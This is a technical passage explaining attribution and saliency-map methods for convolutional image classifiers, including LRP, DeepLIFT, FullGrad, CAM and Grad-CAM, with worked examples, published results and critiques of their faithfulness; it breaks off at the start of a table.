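Bach and colleagues stress that this conservation rule does not determine a unique map or even guarantee a sensible one. For instance, dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution would conserve the total but give every pixel the same sign as the score, even pixels that are evidence against the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is therefore a family of methods that differ in how they divide the relevance.

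The basic rule follows the forward pass. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, the share it receives from $k$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

and its own relevance is the sum of the shares from all the units it feeds. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received 4 from one input and −1 from another. Their sum is 3, so the inputs get 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2, which again add up to 6. But if the second input had supplied −3.99, the sum would be 0.01 and the shares would be 2,400 and −2,394. The ε-rule tames such values by adding a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, at the cost of exact conservation.

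Another remedy is the αβ-rule, which normalises positive and negative inputs separately, multiplies the positive part by $\alpha$ and the negative part by $\beta$, and subtracts the second from the first. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must satisfy $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z⁺-rule, which ignores the negative inputs, so the input that supplied 4 gets all 6 units of relevance. Sarpong and Commey warn that some LRP rules can give relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output.

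*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) relaxes the conservation rule so that it holds only up to a multiplying factor. This avoids dividing by small values in dense, convolutional and residual networks, except at the skip connections of residual networks, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The method preserves the relative sizes of the pixels' contributions, which is enough for a heatmap, but the values no longer sum directly to the score.

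### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it divides the difference $\Delta t$ between the actual output and the output for a reference image. The user chooses this image as a baseline. One forward pass on it gives a reference activation for every unit, and the contributions must add up to $\Delta t$.

For each unit the method calculates a multiplier, the change in its output divided by the change in its input. At a ReLU or similar function $y = f(x)$, the "Rescale" rule gives

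$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

while the multiplier of a weighted sum is simply the weight. DeepLIFT then chains the multipliers together as backpropagation chains gradients. In the saturated example, the number entering the ReLU is $1 - x$, which falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The two minus signs around the ReLU cancel, and multiplying 0.5 by the input's change of 2 gives a contribution of 1. This is the same answer as integrated gradients, from a single backward pass.

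The Rescale rule handles interactions between inputs poorly. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, it too gives all the credit to the smaller input, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading because both inputs are relevant. To correct this, their RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative differences separately.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection. The chain rule holds for gradients but not in general for ratios of finite differences, so DeepLIFT and LRP can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. Their example is

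$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

These are equal for all inputs. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know what a classifier's output depends on, because the two networks' outputs depend on the inputs in the same way. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation to integrated gradients, especially for simple models. The approximation broke down in recurrent networks that multiply activations together, where DeepLIFT did not even satisfy completeness.

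### Bias terms, FullGrad and when the methods agree

All these methods have to deal with the network's biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the biases a share of their own. They proved that the score of any ReLU network splits exactly into an input part and a bias part:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

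The first sum is gradient times input, and the second is gradient times bias for every bias $b_j$ in the network. For the saturated example, the input part is 0 and the constant 1 outside the ReLU accounts for the entire output. This method needs no baseline, but attributing the output to a constant may not help a user who wants to know which pixels mattered.

In a CNN the bias part can still be informative, because each filter applies its bias at every position and the gradient varies from position to position. Multiplying the bias by the gradient at each position therefore gives a grid like a feature map. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these grids, rescales each grid to between 0 and 1, and stretches it to the size of the image. It processes the input part in the same way and adds everything together to make the heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the heatmap is therefore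 an approximation, and its values no longer add up to the score. Wang and colleagues add that it leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. FullGrad did well in Srinivas and Fleuret's tests of removing pixels. They also used it to choose which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. That task depends on the sign of the evidence, and FullGrad did poorly at it until they dropped the absolute values and the rescaling.

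The table shows the credit each method assigns to $x$ in this section's two toy networks, both of which output 1. Baselines and references are zero, and LRP includes the bias in its denominator.

| Method | $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ | $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 11$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 11 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0 | 11 |
| Full gradients, input part | 0 (biases get 1) | 11 (bias gets −10) |
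| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 1 |

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, showed that LRP agrees with gradient times input for ReLU networks in general. Ancona and colleagues later derived this result by showing that the ε-rule is equivalent to backpropagation with the gradient at each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For ReLU, that ratio equals the gradient. For SoftPlus, it can become very large when the input is near zero, and the ε-rule then produced meaningless maps.

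With a zero baseline, all five methods in the table give the same result for a ReLU network without biases. Doubling every pixel value in such a network doubles the score, and the gradient is the same at every point between the zero image and the photograph, so averaging it along the path changes nothing. Any disagreement between the methods about a ReLU network therefore comes from its biases, which are not negligible. Many CNNs use batch normalisation layers to rescale activations. Srinivas and Fleuret count the running averages in these layers as implicit biases, and found that they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

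Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that a saliency map cannot in general be complete if, within each region where a ReLU network computes a single weighted sum, the map depends only on that sum's weights and bias. This local property seems reasonable to require, but for an image of $D$ pixel values the sum has $D + 1$ parameters and the map has only $D$ numbers, so the map must lose some information.

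Integrated gradients are complete but lack the local property. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assign 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$ at the point (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4), although the same formula applies at both points. They call this counter-intuitive, since $x_1$ has the steeper slope at both. But a contribution measured from zero should behave this way, because the path from zero to (1.5, 1.5) runs mostly through the region where $x_2$ has the steeper slope.

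### Propagation rules that lose the class

The z⁺-rule produces clean maps, but they barely depend on the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why. Under this rule, passing relevance back through one layer means multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries, and passing it through many layers means multiplying by a chain of such matrices. Each step mixes the relevance of different units and makes different starting points more alike. With two units per layer and the matrix

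$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

relevance that starts entirely on one unit becomes (0.7, 0.3), and relevance that starts on the other becomes (0.4, 0.6). After three layers the results are (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444). Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a chain converges to a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting point into the same pattern and changes only its overall size. Since a heatmap is rescaled for display, the last layers then have almost no influence on it, although they decide the class.

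Sixt's team tested this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images, comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The converging methods scored very close to 1 on an index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The αβ-rule with its usual values of 2 and 1 also converged, even though it includes negative evidence. Higher values slowed the convergence on VGG-16 but gave noisy maps. Only DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input, did not converge. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative contributions can turn into each other at every layer, and when the team prevented this, DeepLIFT converged too.

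One practical fix for LRP is to use the basic rule for the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule only for the convolutional ones. Sarpong and Commey describe such combinations as more faithful in experiments than any single rule. Sixt and colleagues found that this combination made VGG-16 maps respond to the class, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas while the fine detail stayed the same. It did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. Another fix subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the class of interest. This reveals a difference between them but does not remove the convergence.

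*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these maps differently. It argues that they represent the input information the network used in its decision, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each input. It also mentions that they have successfully exposed spurious correlations. This defence may justify using the maps to see what kind of detail a network picks up, but it does not help a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

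Recent results support the original criticism. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) applied older and newer rules to VGG-16 and compared the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. Every rule except the basic one ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes, because the class entered the calculation only at the output layer.

### The impossibility theorems

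Integrated gradients do respond to the class, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) questions what a user can infer from them. The saturated example shows the difficulty. With one input and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the contribution to equal $f(2) - f(0)$. The contribution is therefore 1 for $\min(x, 1)$, for $x/2$, and for a function that rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 1$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 2$. But at $x = 2$ the first function is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling.

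The theorems extend this to networks with many inputs. They apply to methods that are complete and, in a particular sense, linear: if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then each feature's contribution must be what it would be for its own function alone. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one pixel varies by up to $\delta$, for example that it rises or that it falls. For any decision procedure based only on the map,

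$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each term is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. Tossing a coin does equally well. A procedure that is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model must be wrong at least 90% of the time for some falling ones.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the pixel must be able to vary continuously over a range that extends more than $\delta$ on either side of its value, and the baseline must have some chance of lying in the outer part of that range. With a single baseline image, the pixel must therefore differ from its baseline value by more than $\delta$. The theorem does not cover a black pixel with a black baseline, but integrated gradients give such a pixel a score of zero whatever the network computes. Second, the class of possible models must include functions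 that behave as hypothesised near the image and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

The second assumption excludes linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. The theorems also do not cover plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, but that integrated gradients can fail even at this because they also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, near the baseline.

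The result concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau's team trained ten CNNs on each of three datasets of small images, then used the maps to predict whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing, and so did plain gradients and SmoothGrad, so the experiment gives no reason to replace one kind of map with another. It tested ten single pixels per image, whereas people usually interpret whole regions of a heatmap. The theorem, however, extends to groups of pixels.

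Completeness still holds, so an integrated gradients map remains a valid account of how the score changes from the baseline to the image. But it is a mistake to use the map to predict what would happen if someone edited the image. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the edits and running the network again. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

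## Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) traces the class score back only to the last feature maps, whereas integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT trace it back to the pixels. In a network with global average pooling, the score is a single weighted sum of the values in these maps, so it is easy to divide among their positions. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) later extended it to networks with other final layers.

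### Exchanging the two sums

With global average pooling, the score is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps. Writing out the averages and changing the order of addition gives

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The network computes the first expression, averaging each feature map and then weighting the averages. The second expression weights the feature maps first and averages at the end. The result is the same, but the second version has an intermediate step with one value for each position. This grid is the class activation map:

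$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Take a network with two feature maps of four cells each,

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and weights of 1 and 0.5 for the class. Both feature maps have an average of 1, so the score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The class activation map is

$$M_c = 1 \cdot f_1 + 0.5 \cdot f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

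and its average is 6/4 = 1.5. The top left cell accounts for two thirds of the score and each of the bottom cells for a sixth.

The values in the map, divided by $Z$, are contributions that add up exactly to the score, apart from a bias that Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected classification. The baseline is a grid of zeros rather than a black image. This last step is linear, so saturation is not a problem there. However, the score is divided exactly only among the cells of the grid, and we cannot tell from the derivation which pixels produced a cell's value.

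Every class uses the same feature maps with different weights, so the class activation maps for one photograph can differ greatly between classes. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. The weights also show which patterns the network relies on for a class in general. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the feature maps with the largest weights for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

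Each class activation map explains only one logit. A region that supports "dome" and "palace" equally will be hot in both maps, although it does not affect which class scores higher. To see which regions led the network to score "dome" above "palace", a user can subtract the "palace" map from the "dome" map. The average value of the resulting map is the difference between the two logits.

The same exchange of sums works for more than grid cells. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) applies it to microscope slides of tissue divided into tiles. The network averages the tiles' features before classifying the slide, so the formula gives each tile's importance. The paper cites this as the main reason for choosing average pooling.

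### The architecture it requires

The derivation needs a network whose last convolutional layer leads directly to global average pooling and then to one linear layer. Many networks of the time had a different structure. VGG-16 and the older AlexNet passed their feature maps through several fully connected layers, so no single weight connected a feature map to a class.

Zhou's team therefore removed the networks' fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, and put global average pooling and a new linear layer on top. They trained the modified networks further on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. GoogLeNet, another CNN, already used average pooling, but its last grid had only 7×7 cells, so the team removed its final convolutional layers to get a 14×14 grid.

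These changes cost some accuracy, as the classification errors on the ImageNet validation set show.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

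Zhou and colleagues say that accuracy typically falls by 1 to 2 percentage points. This fits the top-5 errors, but the top-1 errors rose by 2 to 3 points, and by far more for the first version of AlexNet. The map also explains the rebuilt network, so it can't show with certainty why the original VGG-16 made a mistake.

Many newer networks already meet this requirement. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNets and DenseNets among the CNNs with the right structure. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes global average pooling as widely used in modern image classifiers, and treats the grid of class scores as directly readable from such networks.

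Average pooling also encourages a network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, whereas global max pooling can give a high score from a strong response to just one part. In the example above, $f_2$ has two cells with the value 2. If one of them fell to 0, the maximum would still be 2, but the average would drop from 1 to 0.5.

Zhou's team tested this by training GoogLeNet with each type of pooling. The two versions classified about equally well, with top-1 errors of 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling. The top-5 localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. This localisation difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from a single type of network.

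### Finding objects without training on boxes

Zhou and colleagues turned a class activation map into a box by drawing it around the largest connected area with values above 20% of the map's maximum. They did not need GraphCut, which Simonyan and colleagues had used to turn gradient maps into object outlines. On the ImageNet validation set, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0%. The error was 49.3% for the original GoogLeNet, which had a coarser grid, and 50.6% for gradient maps from that original network.

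On the test set of the ILSVRC contest the error was 42.9%. The team lowered it to 37.1% by using the five permitted guesses for a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third, instead of one box for each of the top five. The network and its maps were the same, so the improvement of almost six points in the better-known result came from the guessing strategy. For comparison, AlexNet and GoogLeNet had errors of 34.2% and 26.7% when trained with boxes.

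In another experiment, the team trained a new linear classifier on the pooled features to tell 200 bird species apart. It classified 63.0% of the test images correctly. They then used class activation maps to find the bird, cropped each image to the resulting box and classified the crop, which raised accuracy to 67.8%. Cropping to boxes drawn by people gave 70.5%. Only 41.0% of the automatic boxes, compared with 5.5% expected by chance, reached an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5 with the human box, meaning their overlap was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

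### Grad-CAM: weights from averaged gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* to produce maps for existing networks without rebuilding or retraining them. In VGG-16, no weight links a feature map directly to a class, so they used a gradient instead.

The method first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It then backpropagates from the logit of the chosen class to these feature maps, which gives a gradient for every cell. The average gradient over a feature map becomes its weight:

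$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L_c(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\right)$$

Finally, interpolation between neighbouring cells enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The backward pass stops at the chosen layer, so computing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The backward pass can start from any differentiable output, such as the score for a word in an image caption.

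If every cell of feature map $k$ rose by the same small amount $t$, the score would change by about $Z\alpha_k^c t$. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ therefore measures how sensitive the score is to more of the pattern across the whole image. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough contribution for each cell, much as gradient times input does for pixels. The weight reflects only the effect of small changes, so in a network with several layers above the chosen one, Grad-CAM can miss an essential feature map when the score is saturated.

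Selvaraju and colleagues included the final ReLU because they were interested only in evidence for the class, and they expected negative areas to belong to other objects in the picture. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that the ReLU gives every region with a negative influence an importance of zero, so a reader cannot distinguish such a region from one with no influence.

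### Why the two methods agree

On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same map as class activation mapping, up to a constant factor and the ReLU. Each cell of feature map $k$ enters the score of such a network once, multiplied by $w_k^c/Z$. Its gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

which is the same at every position. Averaging $Z$ identical numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$ and

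$$L_c(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{ReLU}\big(M_c(x,y)\big)$$

In the earlier example $Z$ is 4, so the gradient is 0.25 in every cell of the first feature map and 0.125 in every cell of the second. The weighted sum is

$$0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.125 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

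This is a quarter of the class activation map. Software usually rescales a heatmap to a maximum of 1 before colouring it, which makes the two maps identical.

The ReLU makes a difference only if the class activation map has negative cells, an exception that Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) mention in a short companion paper, also called *Grad-CAM*. If the second weight in the example were −0.5, the class activation map would be

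$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the score 0.5. Grad-CAM would show only the top left cell. Its values would then no longer average to the score, because the evidence against the class would be missing.

A fuller version of the paper, Selvaraju (2016), lists identical localisation errors for both methods on GoogLeNet, 60.09% for top-1 and 49.34% for top-5. This agrees with the proof but is probably not an independent check, because the figures match, to the second decimal, those Zhou's team had already published for GoogLeNet, even though the two teams used different thresholds for drawing boxes.

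The proof also suggests how to build a network that needs no separate method for making maps. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) assigns each class its own group of feature maps in the second-to-last layer and computes the class score from the group's average. The feature maps in that group then have equal weights and all others have zero weight, so averaging the group gives the Grad-CAM map. One forward pass produces the maps for all classes. Like the original method, this requires a specially built network.

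### Localisation results and design choices

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with three other methods on the ImageNet validation set. These included the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues and c-MWP, which traces a class back through the network with a probabilistic winner-take-all rule. They drew boxes as Zhou's team had, but with a threshold of 15% of the maximum.

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 classification error |
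|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| Class activation mapping, rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 12.20% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the two methods that used the same network. Its small lead over class activation mapping in the top-1 column is less meaningful, because a wrong label also counts as a localisation error and the network rebuilt for class activation mapping mislabelled more images. Among the images that each network labelled correctly, the box was right for 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with class activation mapping. Grad-CAM's advantage over class activation mapping here is that it doesn't require changing the classifier.

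In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its hottest point lies on an object of the right class. Selvaraju's team extended the game to the classifier's five most likely classes and also gave credit when a map stayed below a threshold everywhere for a class absent from the picture. On this version, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. Maps can also serve as rough seeds for training a network to outline objects. Selvaraju's team reported that a network trained with Grad-CAM seeds reached an IoU of 49.6% on a standard set of photographs, compared with 44.6% for seeds from class activation mapping.

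The team also varied individual parts of the method. These tests used one crop of each image instead of ten, so the standard version's error is higher than in the table above.

| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Deconvolution rule in the backward pass | 83.95% |
| Guided backpropagation rule in the backward pass | 59.14% |
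| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Largest gradient instead of the average | 59.96% |

Removing the final ReLU raised the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values indicate confusion between several classes in the picture. Rescaling may also contribute. If a program rescales the map with cells of 4, 0, −1 and −1 to run from 0 to 1, the cell with no evidence gets a value of 0.2, which is above the 15% threshold, so it would end up inside the box.

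The deconvolution rule did worst. Selvaraju concludes that the negative gradients it blocks also carry important information about the class. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the guided rule blocks them too and did slightly better than the standard method. Unlike the guided rule, the deconvolution rule ignores which units were active in the forward pass, and this seems to be the main reason it did worse.

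Two of the changes lowered the error, but the team adopted neither. The guided rule made the maps for different classes harder to tell apart, and absolute gradients made them look somewhat worse. The test barely detects such faults because most ImageNet photographs show objects of only one class, so a map that highlighted the main object regardless of the class would score well on it.

### Guided Grad-CAM

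A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat in a photograph, but it is too coarse to show whether the network used the stripes, the ears or the eyes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined it with the sharper maps from guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel:

$$G_c = \text{enlarge}(L_c) \odot B_c$$

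Here $B_c$ is the guided backpropagation map and $\odot$ is pixelwise multiplication. Suppose an edge on a cat and an edge on a dog beside it both have a value of 0.8 in $B_c$, and the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" is 0.9 on the cat and 0.1 on the dog. The product is 0.72 for the cat's edge and 0.08 for the dog's. In the team's example, the result showed the cat's stripes and left out the dog. Replacing guided backpropagation with deconvolution gave similar pictures with more artefacts.

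People who saw these combined maps recognised the intended class more often than people who saw guided backpropagation alone. But the fine detail in the maps is less trustworthy than the location. If guided backpropagation mostly recovers the image, as Nie and colleagues argue, then almost all the information about the class comes from the coarse map, and guided backpropagation fills in whatever edges the photograph has in the highlighted area. The cat's stripes would then appear even if the classifier had recognised the cat by its face.

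### Maps from negated gradients

Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the areas that count against a class:

$$\alpha_k^{c,-} = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same. Since every weight changes sign, so does the weighted sum, and the ReLU now keeps exactly the cells that it removed before. In the example with weights of 1 and −0.5, ordinary Grad-CAM shows the top left cell and the negated version the two bottom cells:

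$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues applied this to a photograph of a cat and a dog, producing one negated map for each animal. They call such maps counterfactual explanations, because removing what is in the highlighted area should make the network more confident in the class. Their example pictures do not test this prediction, since it concerns an edited picture. The gradients describe small changes to the feature maps, whereas erasing a dog is a large change to the image. However, the negated map takes very little computation and restores information that the ordinary map leaves out.

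### What the coarse grid and the averaging leave out

For a 224×224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 gives a 14×14 grid, so each cell stands for a square 16 pixels wide. On ResNet-18 the grid is only 7×7 and each cell is 32 pixels wide, as *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* notes. The smooth outlines in a finished heatmap come from the interpolation, not the network. Objects thinner than a cell can disappear. When Selvaraju's team used Grad-CAM to train a network to outline objects, the network missed bicycles, which the team attributed to the low resolution. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps locate objects less well.

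Averaging the gradients causes a different problem, which does not arise on the last layer of a network with global average pooling, where all the gradients in a feature map are equal. In other networks they can differ from cell to cell. Suppose a network has a single feature map and a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each position:

$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

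The top left cell adds 6 to the score and the bottom right cell subtracts 3. The gradients are equal to the weights, and their average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average, which gives both cells a value of 0.75. The bottom right cell therefore appears to support the class as strongly as the top left cell, even though it lowers the score. The final ReLU does not correct this, because the averaging has already removed the minus sign.

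Draelos and Carin identified this flaw and measured its effect on two CNNs that end in a single fully connected layer without global average pooling. For such networks, multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the exact contributions, and their alternative method, HiResCAM, is based on this. The Grad-CAM maps differed from these contributions for all 20 classes tested. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had recognised lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while the exact contributions lay in the lungs.

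Yet on the photographs, Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines of the objects slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. Draelos and Carin suspect this is because averaging spreads the heat beyond the areas the network used, covering more of the object. If they are right, a good localisation score can result partly from this error.

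Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, modified VGG-16 so that part of the correct saliency map is known in advance. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lowest nine rows of its last 14×14 grid to the next layer, which prevents the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, from affecting the output. The network still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for a version without this restriction.

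The team then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one of them in the area that the network cannot use. To measure the heat in this area, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on images pasted together from photographs and 21.6% on images from a generative model. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 49%, so the heat was concentrated in the visible part, but any heat in the blocked area is an error. This error arises because the convolutional filters respond to both animals and Grad-CAM applies the same weight at every position in a feature map.

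Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that for a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters, and half of its grid blocked, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with random weights the weighted sum in a blocked cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average is positive only because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The experiment with the trained network is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

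Rescaling also removes information about how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the Grad-CAM map for that class still highlighted the cat. They regard this as robustness to the attack. But the map explains the "tiger cat" logit, which may have changed very little, since an airliner logit about 37 higher than it is enough to produce such a probability. A user who saw only the heatmap could not tell that the network had given "tiger cat" a probability near zero.

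## Other ways of weighting the feature maps

Grad-CAM multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same number, the average gradient. Researchers have since proposed many replacements for this number. Most of their methods fit one formula,

$$L_c(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k m_k(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)\right)$$

and differ in the multiplier $m_k(x,y)$, which can be a single number for each feature map or a separate one for each cell. In this section, $g_k(x,y)$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the cell at $(x,y)$ in feature map $k$.

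### An example where averaging hides the main evidence

Take two feature maps and suppose that a single fully connected layer, with a separate weight for every cell and no bias, turns them into the class score. The gradients are then equal to the weights:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad g_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad g_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

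The score is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. The top left cell contributes 4, and each of the bottom cells contributes 1.

Grad-CAM's weights are the average gradients, −0.5 and 0.25. The weighted sum is

$$-0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the final ReLU sets the top left cell to zero, although it supplies two thirds of the score. The first weight is negative only because of three cells in which the pattern does not occur. Their gradients describe what would happen if it did, and in the actual score they are multiplied by zero.

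The table shows what the other methods do with the same numbers.

| Method | Multiplier | Top row of the map | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
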